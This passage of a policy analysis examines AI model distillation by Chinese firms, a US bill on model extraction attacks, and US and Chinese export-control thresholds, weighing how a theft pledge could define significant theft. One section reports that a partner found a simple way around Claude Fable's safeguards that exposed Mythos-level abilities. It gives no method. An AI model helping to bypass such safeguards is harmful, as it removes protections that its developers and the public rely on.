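The formula used earlier for algorithmic secrets can convert this into time. If the computing used for frontier models grows fivefold a year, a tenfold gap equals about 17 months of growth. If distillation makes the student's computing twice as effective, the gap shrinks to 12 months. It shrinks to nine months if the computing is three times as effective, and to five months if it is five times as effective. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months, which is consistent with Epoch's guess. But better methods, smuggled chips or tests that favor the Chinese models could produce the same lag.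 The formula also covers all distillation, including uses that nobody objects to.

CNAS explains why nobody has directly measured how much distillation helps. A researcher would have to train the same Chinese model twice under identical conditions, with and without the American models' answers. That would require the company's starting model, its private data and a collection of answers scattered among several American providers, and the training alone would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and programming tests than on abstract puzzles. Distillation would produce that pattern, but so would Chinese companies working harder on the skills their customers pay for.

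CNAS therefore relies on inference. It argues that competent companies in a fiercely competitive market would not keep distilling if it brought them nothing, and quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, who said that Chinese AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts". But distillation is cheap, which weakens this argument. In 2025 Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens of text from Sonnet, its mid-range model, so 100 billion tokens would cost $1.5 million. A company might well spend that even if it expected only a small improvement.

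CNAS also points out that China has a less developed industry for making expert training data, and infers that Chinese companies may depend on answers from American models instead. But Chinese developers reportedly buy expert data from American companies too. The NSA, CISA and FBI go further than CNAS and say that distillation makes development significantly faster and cheaper, but the published summary gives no figure for either. Anthropic also did not publish any measurement of how much distillation had improved a Chinese model.

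### What the companies could have had anyway

A company shut out of Claude could distill a free model instead. The example of Countries A and B shows how much worse the result could be. A's newest model scores 100, the best free model 95 and B's own best model 92, and everyone gains a point a month. Suppose that a student ends up three points below its teacher, and that collecting the answers and training the student takes two months. By then, B's own best model would score 94. A student trained on the free model would score 92, the same as B's best model at the start, and one trained on A's newest model would score 97.

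After two months, however, the free models also score 97, so copying has gained B nothing relative to them. Without copying, B's own models would have reached 94. Against that baseline, B has a three-point lead that shrinks to zero over the next three months, for a total of 4.5 point-months. Stealing A's newest weights was worth 32 point-months on the same baseline.

If B instead distills repeatedly, with a new student model ready every time A improves its own, B stays three points above where it would otherwise have been for as long as it has access. Over a year that comes to 36 point-months, slightly more than the gain from stealing the weights once. Judging a single campaign on its own would therefore miss most of the benefit.

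The best free model is also a questionable baseline here, because the strongest free models are Chinese and were made by the companies accused of copying. CNAS adds that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can freely distill from that developer's model. If American companies blocked every campaign, free models might improve more slowly, and the baseline would be lower. A panel that judged each company separately against the best free model could therefore find that none had gained significantly, even if together they had gained a great deal.

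Distillation also has limits that theft of weights does not. A rival can only distill a model that its developer lets people use. Ordinary customer accounts, genuine or fake, gave no access to Claude Mythos Preview, so they could not have been used to copy it. Epoch AI mentions holding back the best models as one way for leading companies to stay ahead. It also cites Lambert's view that a student model can't learn to reason across many kinds of task from another model's answers alone, and still needs large-scale practice by trial and error on its own developer's chips.

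### Whether it is theft

In his memorandum, NSTM-4, Kratsios condemned "industrial-scale" distillation by foreign entities, mainly in China, but recognised that developers legitimately use the technique to make smaller models. The memorandum imposed no penalty. The administration promised to share information with American companies, help them coordinate and develop good defensive practice, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable, according to The Tribune's *US flags industrial-scale AI model distillation by Chinese firms*.

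Members of Congress have tried to define the offence. U.S. Congress' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced on 15 April, would penalise foreigners who carry out a "model extraction attack". The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, a Bloomberg report on an earlier draft, described the target as "improper query-and-copy techniques". The bill defines an attack as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another AI model, if the person doing it also meets any one of three conditions:

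- they get around the owner's access controls, identity checks or geographic limits;
- they use false or unauthorised credentials;
- they break terms of use that specifically forbid training another model on the outputs.

The bill sets no minimum number of queries and requires no proof that the copy improved. Volume, coordination between accounts and a match with another model's development schedule count only as evidence of the copier's purpose. The State Department would have to assess the damage successful attacks had done to the economy and national security, but it could put a company on its public list of attackers regardless of the damage. Officials would also have to vote on whether to add offenders to the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, but only for attacks after the first assessment. The president could freeze the assets of anyone the assessment identified.

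The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to none in April (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). The bill had apparently not become law by mid-November, when Hansen, writing in a Brown University student magazine, was still urging the federal government to pass it (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). In October a bipartisan group proposed a milder measure, under which the federal standards agency would write guidance on countering distillation (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

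Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called the practice unacceptable. In July he told Fox Business that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, according to AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026). He did not explain what the watermarks were. If he meant traces of an American model's style, they would be weak evidence of deliberate copying, because text written by American models is now so common on the web that any developer collecting web pages will pick some up. DeepSeek gave that explanation for the OpenAI text in its own training data.

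The Korea Times reported that US officials wanted to raise distillation at the September talks, but no published text from the talks contains a commitment on it. AsiaOne reported that the administration had held off blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. This suggests that US officials, whatever they call the copying in public, have so far not considered it worth a break with China.

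China's commerce ministry called the agencies' accusations groundless on 9 September. It described distillation as "common practice" among AI developers worldwide, suggested that American companies might be distilling Chinese models, and promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to The Business Times' *China ‘willing’ to hold AI talks with US despite row over models* (2026).

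The ministry is right that the technique is standard, but the American complaint is that the Chinese companies lacked permission. An American company that trains on the answers of DeepSeek-R1 has DeepSeek's permission. The charge of double standards is harder to dismiss for training data in general. Authors and publishers have sued American developers for training on their work without permission, and the developers have mostly defended this as fair use. They would have to explain why learning from a novelist's book without consent is lawful while learning from a model's answers is theft. Their best reply is probably that the Chinese companies allegedly lied to get access, while training on a purchased book involves no such deception.

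Existing law covers some of this conduct. CNAS thinks using false credentials may be wire fraud and may violate the American law against unauthorised access to computers. Trade-secret law fits less well, because an answer that a company sells to any customer is not a secret. Providers' usual terms also give customers the rights to outputs, though they forbid using them to build competing models. Reasoning that the provider deliberately hides is closer to a secret. According to The Straits Times, a House committee report seen by Bloomberg nonetheless called for the Commerce Department to treat all model extraction as "industrial espionage".

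Under a pledge modelled on the 2015 agreement, the commercial motive that was so hard to prove in other cases would be easy to prove here, because the accused are companies building commercial products. But the pledge would bind governments. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which The Next Web noted is cautious wording for such a detailed advisory. Awareness would not be enough to show that China had supported the campaigns. Unless American officials could show that Beijing had paid for the accounts, supplied the chips for the purpose or told the companies what to copy, China would not have broken the pledge, however much its companies had gained. To cover distillation, the pledge would have to commit each government to restraining its companies, which is a much bigger commitment than restraining its own spies.

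### Four places to draw the line

Even if the two governments agreed to that, they would still have to decide which distillation counts. The table applies four possible rules to five cases, the first based on Stanford's Alpaca and the last on what any developer may do with R1.

| Case | Breach of terms | Fraud | More than 1 million exchanges | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students train a small model on 52,000 answers bought under their own names | Yes, if they compete with the provider | No | No | None that matters |
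| A programmer in China uses a false address to get help with code | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude | Yes | Yes | No | Unknown |
| MiniMax's 13 million exchanges with Claude | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| A company trains on the answers of a free model | No | No | Nobody is counting | Possibly large |

A breach of terms is easy to establish, because the terms are public and the provider can usually see what its customers asked. But using it as the test would let private companies decide what a treaty forbids, and a company could widen the offence overnight by changing its terms. It would also cover the students. The bill still makes a breach of terms sufficient, though its penalties are discretionary and apply only to foreigners.

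Fraud is a better test of wrongdoing. Both countries punish people who lie to obtain a service, so China could accept the rule without conceding that distillation is theft. The provider also holds much of the evidence, such as false names and shared payment methods. Without the bill's additional requirement that the person was building another model, the test would also catch the programmer. It also doesn't measure the size of a campaign, so it treats DeepSeek and MiniMax alike. CNAS's definition of adversarial distillation includes the words "at scale" but sets no threshold.

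The number of queries is a poor measure of whether a theft is significant. Ten thousand programming sessions of a million tokens each total 10 billion tokens, while a million short questions of 2,000 tokens each total only 2 billion. A limit of a million exchanges would catch the second and miss the first. A company could also stay under the limit by spreading its questions among providers, none of which would see the total. Counting tokens would fix the first problem but not the second, and it would undervalue grading, which may account for most of what the copying model learns despite using little text. A count is more useful for deciding when to investigate, which is how inspectors use the IAEA's figure of 8 kg of plutonium.

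Measured gain is the only one of the four that corresponds to uplift. CNAS's objections rule out an exact measurement, but a rough one seems feasible because the provider may still have a log of the questions and answers. An evaluator could take an earlier open-weight model from the accused company and train one copy on the logged answers and another on the best free model's answers to the same questions. The difference between the copies would show how much the provider's model had added to what the company could have done lawfully. This would cost far less than training a frontier model because it repeats only the later stages of training.

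The result would still be approximate. The log would not include answers from other providers, and the developer might have no log of answers sold through cloud companies, because some of those companies promise not to share customers' data. The evaluator might also choose training methods better or worse than the accused company's. The developer would have to give sensitive records to somebody both governments trusted, and it would have an incentive to select the ones most damaging to the accused company.

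The frontier advances by about 1.25 ECI points a month. If the copy that learned from Claude beat the other copy by less than that, the campaign would have saved its owner less than about a month, and the injured government could complain of fraud but would have no strong case for retaliation. To avoid the subscription problem, the evaluator would have to test a year's answers from all of a company's campaigns together.

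## Thresholds tied to the frontier: export rules for AI models in 2025 and 2026

Governments that regulate exports have already had to decide which AI models are too valuable to export freely. A no-theft pledge would restrain thieves rather than owners, but it would also need a line between the models that matter and the rest. The United States drew such a line in January 2025 and dropped it four months later. In June 2026 it restricted two models by name for 18 days, and in October China proposed its own line.

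### The Diffusion Rule's control on weights

The American threshold was part of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, published it five days before Joe Biden left office. Most of the rule concerned sales of advanced chips, but it also added model weights to the list of controlled technologies, under the classification number ECCN 4E091.

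The entry covered the weights of any closed model trained with 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) or more arithmetic operations. The count included later training, such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and preparing the data. A company needed a licence to send such weights abroad, and officials would normally refuse one. The main exception was for organisations based in the United States or 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, if they met security conditions. Foreigners could still use the models over the internet.

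BIS chose training compute as "a reasonable proxy" for performance and promised to consider better measures as they appeared. It explained that models trained with less than 10^26 operations were already stored all over the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would achieve nothing. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

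The rule exempted published weights. BIS knew of no open-weight model above the threshold, and it judged that the benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best published one, because anyone who wanted to misuse AI would have "no incentive" to divert a model worse than one they could download for free. The regulation thus relied on the same argument that supports measuring a theft against the best open-weight model. The threshold could therefore "float upwards" as published models improved, in the words of *The Parting Blow*, a note by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Exporters could classify their own models or ask BIS to do it.

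Under a separate allowance, developers could fine-tune a published model and keep the exemption if the extra training took no more than 2 × 10^25 operations, or a quarter of the computing needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. (ArentFox Schiff gives the first figure as 2.5 × 10^25.) BIS called this a relatively small amount, but Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took only about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. A company could have added five times that much computing and still needed no licence under this entry. A defence contractor could have used the allowance to train a published model to break into networks, and kept the result secret.

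The control on weights never took practical effect. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, BIS said it would rescind the rule, told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as defunct in its entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*.

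### What the compute line would have caught

The models released during 2025 show how well the threshold would have worked. Epoch AI estimated the training compute of several and scored them on its capabilities index. It calls its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

| Model | Released | Training operations | ECI score | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (open weights) | January 2025 | 4 × 10^24 | 139 | No |
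| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139 | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 | No |

If the estimates are right, the threshold would have covered Grok 3 but not GPT-5, the strongest of the four models. Grok 3 was no better than a model anyone could have downloaded a month earlier.

The exemption for weaker closed models might not have covered Grok 3, because BIS described it in two ways. BIS's explanation exempted closed models "less powerful" than the best open model. The note attached to the entry instead exempts a closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model. Grok 3 was as capable as R1 but had used almost ninety times as many training operations, so it would have failed the test in the note.

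Under the note, the threshold could only have risen once matching the best open model took more than 10^26 operations. By 20 October 2026 the largest released Chinese model had taken only about 2 × 10^25, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Since most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, the floating threshold might not have moved in 21 months, even though open models had improved enormously. Officials could have avoided this by asking how many operations a less efficient developer would need, but the answer would have depended on which developer they chose.

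Over time, a fixed threshold would also miss new models as capable as those BIS was worried about while still covering obsolete ones. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, in line with the studies RAND cites, then by October 2026 a developer could match an early-2025 model trained with 10^26 operations using about 1.5 × 10^25, less than the largest Chinese models used. Meanwhile, leading American companies keep using more computing, so a growing number of their old models exceed the threshold.

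### Two Anthropic models, restricted by name

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*). The two are versions of the same model, and Fable has extra safeguards that make it suitable for the public. Anthropic switched both off for all its customers.

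The government acted after a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, reported a way around Fable's safeguards that gave it the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic answered that the workarounds were simple and that similar ones existed for other publicly available models. This only partly answers the government, because Anthropic would also have had to show that another available model, with its safeguards bypassed, could do as much as Mythos.

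In the last week of June, officials let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to "trusted" American organisations, according to Gokkoyun's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). They lifted the controls on both Fable and Mythos on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on security and report malicious activity involving its models, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. The department reserved the right to bring back the licensing requirement.

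The 2026 order does not appear to be public, but it reportedly stopped foreigners from using the models at all. It was based on what one model could do, regardless of how much computing was used to train it. The 2025 Diffusion Rule, by contrast, did not restrict online access and let foreign staff of American companies work with controlled weights.

In a pledge, each government could give the other a list of models whose theft it would treat as serious. The great advantage of naming models is that nobody has to argue about a threshold. But the most valuable entries would be unreleased models, and the other side's spies could learn from the list what to look for. Each government would also have to know about these models and update the list as companies trained new ones.

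### China's "world-leading" models

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control catalogue. Twenty-three of them concern AI, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The ministries took comments until 15 November (Shivam, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, 2026), and two days later Ding and Anderson still described the text as a draft. Exporters must already register any transfer of the 40 technologies in advance, including transfers they have begun but not finished.

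Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests. According to ChinaTalk, the tests are 10^26 training operations, 2 trillion parameters, or capability at a "global leading" level. A note defines "global leading" as ranking in the world's top ten in public evaluations by mainstream testing organisations or large industrial platforms. The ranking can be for overall performance, specialised abilities, volume of use, safety, training efficiency or other qualities.

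Reports disagree on whether the controls cover only models trained on "important data", which Chinese regulators define broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. The Straits Times describes the controls as applying to models trained on such data, while Shivam presents these models as a separate category alongside those that pass the technical tests. If a model must meet both conditions, the draft covers far fewer models.

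The Chinese controls would cover not only weights but also key checkpoints, source code, architecture designs and methods for making training and use more efficient. They would therefore include the algorithmic secrets that the Diffusion Rule's entry on weights left out. They would not apply to technology that is already public or to access through an app, a website or a programming interface, and the government promises automatic licences for open-source exports. A pledge that took its list of protected items from either the Diffusion Rule or the Chinese draft would therefore not cover distillation through a model's answers.

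The draft separately proposes an outright ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The ban would depend on what a tool can do, with no minimum size.

ChinaTalk finds faults in all three licensing tests. The compute test catches no released Chinese model. The parameter test catches four, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, but developers could keep future models just under the limit. They also have a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, so parameter counts that are unusual now may soon be common.

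The ranking test is the vaguest, since the draft names no ranking body and the existing ones often disagree. A weak but popular model could qualify on volume of use alone. Ranks also don't show how much better one model is than another. If four American companies each had two versions of their best model in the top ten, only two places would be left for everyone else, and the model in eleventh place might be nearly as good as the one in tenth.

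The draft's figure of 10^26 could still help negotiators. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the Diffusion Rule and a Californian safety law, SB 53, use the same figure, and China's commerce ministry says it consulted international practice. A number that both governments already use would be easy to put in a pledge. But if no released Chinese model has reached it, the pledge would at first protect only American models, and Beijing would have little reason to sign.

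### Four designs and three stolen items

These rules suggest four ways a pledge could define a significant theft. A theft could be significant if the stolen model took more than a fixed amount of computing to train, is better than the best open-weight model, is within a set number of months of the frontier, or can perform a dangerous task that no open-weight model can.

The example of Countries A and B can be used to compare them. A's newest model scores 100 and the best open-weight model 95, every developer gains a point a month, and a model scoring 98 can find dangerous software flaws without help. Suppose B steals three models from A:

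- the newest model, which A has not released and which took 5 × 10^26 operations to train;
- a model from six months ago, which scores 94 and took 2 × 10^26 operations;
- a small model distilled from the newest one for security work, which scores only 88 overall and took 5 × 10^24 operations, but finds software flaws as well as a model scoring 98.

| Rule | Unreleased model | Six-month-old model | Small hacking model |
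|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Better overall than the best open-weight model | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Within six months of the frontier | Counts | Counts, just | Doesn't count |
| Does a listed dangerous task that no open-weight model can | Counts | Doesn't count | Counts |

The unreleased model and the small one each give B something it could not have downloaded, but the six-month-old model does not. Only the capability test classifies all three correctly. The compute test wrongly counts the old model because training it took a lot of compute, and wrongly leaves out the small one because training it took little. Much of the small model's ability came from a teacher model whose training compute isn't included in its total.

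A test that compares a model's overall score with that of the best open-weight model fails only on the small model. Drafters could fix this by comparing hacking, biology and other skills separately, which would make the test close to the capability test.

The right number of months for a rule based on months keeps changing. Open-weight models in the example are five months behind, so a six-month window would cover a model worse than a free one. A three-month window would leave out models that score 96, which free models can't yet match. The lag between Chinese and American models has ranged from 4 to 14 months, so any fixed window would soon be too long or too short. Drafters would also have to say whether the months refer to a model's ability or its age. If they meant age, the rule would cover the small hacking model, since A has only just built it.

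The advantage of a window of months is that it still works if companies stop releasing open-weight models. Suppose the best open-weight score stays at 95 for two years while A and B each gain 24 points, reaching 124 and 116. The open-weight rule would count the theft of any model above 95, including many that B's own models had long surpassed. A six-month window would count only thefts of models scoring 118 or more, all better than B's best.

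The capability test has a different weakness. It relies on a list of dangerous tasks chosen beforehand, and an unreleased model could be very valuable without being able to do any of them. If A's newest model doubled the speed of research but was poor at hacking, the test would miss its theft. Counting a theft as significant if it meets either this test or the comparison with open-weight models would cover that case.

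### A thief who publishes

If a rule compares a stolen model with what is freely available, a thief can escape the rule by publishing the model. Suppose B steals A's newest weights and posts them online. The best open-weight model is now as good as the stolen one, so an evaluator who compares the two a month later finds that B has gained nothing. Yet the theft has done more damage than if B had kept the weights private, because every other government and criminal gang can now get the model too. Further thefts from A would also not count unless they produced a better model than the one B posted.

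B could do this less openly by releasing a model trained on the stolen model's answers. Evaluators would see the open-weight baseline rise but might never learn that the theft caused it, because Chinese developers often publish strong models.

The obvious fix is to judge the loss as of the date of the theft. The day before B broke in, the best open-weight model scored 95, so the stolen model was five points ahead, whatever B did with it later. Evaluators estimating how long the lead would have lasted should leave out the stolen model and anything they know to be derived from it, but include models that other developers build independently and anything the owner chooses to publish. For instance, Meta itself removed most of the value of the leaked LLaMA files by releasing Llama 2.

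Judging a theft by its date only works if somebody knows the date. Google needed nineteen months to find Linwei Ding's first uploads. Suppose A discovers in December that B copied its model some time between June, when it was five points ahead of the free models, and November, when the free models had caught up. The theft could have been serious or pointless, depending on the date. If investigators recover the stolen copy, they may be able to match it to one of the developer's saved versions, which would at least rule out earlier dates. Otherwise, the pledge could set the date as the earliest the logs allow, unless the accused government shows that the theft happened later. That would be hard on a government wrongly accused, but without such a rule a thief would gain by hiding the date.

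### A frontier that nobody outside can see

Companies use their best models internally before releasing them, so a rule based on distance from the frontier depends on something the public can't observe. If A's best released model scores 97, outsiders will put the frontier there, and a six-month window will cover models that score as low as 91 instead of 94. By keeping its newest model secret, A would make more of its old models count as significant. A would have to reveal the model to correct the error, and it has no reason to.

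It is just as hard to know how capable the thief's own models are. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* it was quite possible that the Chinese "have things privately that are really, really good". If so, a stolen American model would add less than comparisons of public models suggest. But an accused government could always claim to have better private models without proving it, so public models remain the more practical baseline.

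Knowing which models are public isn't enough to establish what a thief could have done lawfully. Axios reported that the Japanese company Sakana AI had launched Fugu Ultra, a system that switches between publicly available models and, the company says, performs as well as Mythos. If that is true, the right baseline is the best combination of public models rather than the best single one. But some combinations rely on models that their owners host and can switch off, while a thief with its own copy of a model could keep using it.

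Sealed records could reduce the secrecy problem. When a developer finishes training a model, it could run a standard program that turns the weights file into a short code, called a hash, and deposit the hash with a body that both governments trust. The hash reveals nothing about the model. If somebody later steals the model, the developer can show the file to an evaluator, who runs the same program and compares the hashes. A match would prove that the developer had this exact model on the date of the deposit, and the evaluator could then test the model's abilities. Neither step would prove that the developer had no better model. The accused government could use the same method to show that it already had a comparable model before the theft.

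### Tests that stop telling models apart

The Diffusion Rule compared models by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". Benchmarks become less useful for comparing models as scores approach full marks. Suppose a stolen model solves 99 of 100 problems and the best free model solves 97. The gap looks trivial, but the free model fails three times as often. On a harder test, the two might score 60 and 20. A distilled copy of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters shows a milder version of this. It came much closer to R1 in mathematics, where both were near full marks, than on harder science questions.

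This error always favours the accused, because saturated tests make the measured lead smaller than the real one. The error also grows with time, so the theft would appear larger if it were discovered and evaluated quickly than if the same tests were used on later models.

Open-weight models make this problem easier to fix, because anyone who downloaded the best free model of June can still run it in December. After discovering a theft, evaluators could write new and harder problems, which neither developer could have prepared for, and give them to the stolen model and to the free models available at the time of the theft. The two governments would need to agree in advance on who writes the problems, since an author chosen by the injured side could pick ones that suited that side's model.

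### Models that fall below the line and stay dangerous

BIS was considering what a thief would gain when it exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. The exemption did not make those models less dangerous. According to Ding and Anderson, CrowdStrike, an American security company, said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. A closed model of the same ability would be just as useful to those hackers, but they would gain nothing by stealing it because they could get the open one for free.

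A no-theft pledge can therefore ignore such models, though a law on safe release or company security should not. But an old checkpoint can trail the free models overall and still beat them in one skill, such as hacking, and a rule based on overall scores would classify it as obsolete. Its lead in hacking could grow if the Chinese draft becomes law and developers remove more hacking material from training. A researcher told Ding and Anderson that removing this material works reasonably well, though imperfectly.

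Drafters could deal with this by tracking each dangerous skill separately and releasing a model from the rule for a skill only when a free model passes the same test. The rule might then stop covering an old checkpoint for hacking in March and for biology a year later. The tests would need regular revision, and the Diffusion Rule left similar judgements to two American bodies, the AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. China would be unlikely to accept their rulings on its own thefts, so a pledge would need joint tests, or two sets of results and a way to decide between them. It should also specify what happens if the governments can't agree on an update. If the old tests stayed in force, a government that liked them could refuse to revise them, much as cost and politics have kept the IAEA's plutonium figure at 8 kg. If the tests lapsed, either government could end the rule by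 refusing to agree.
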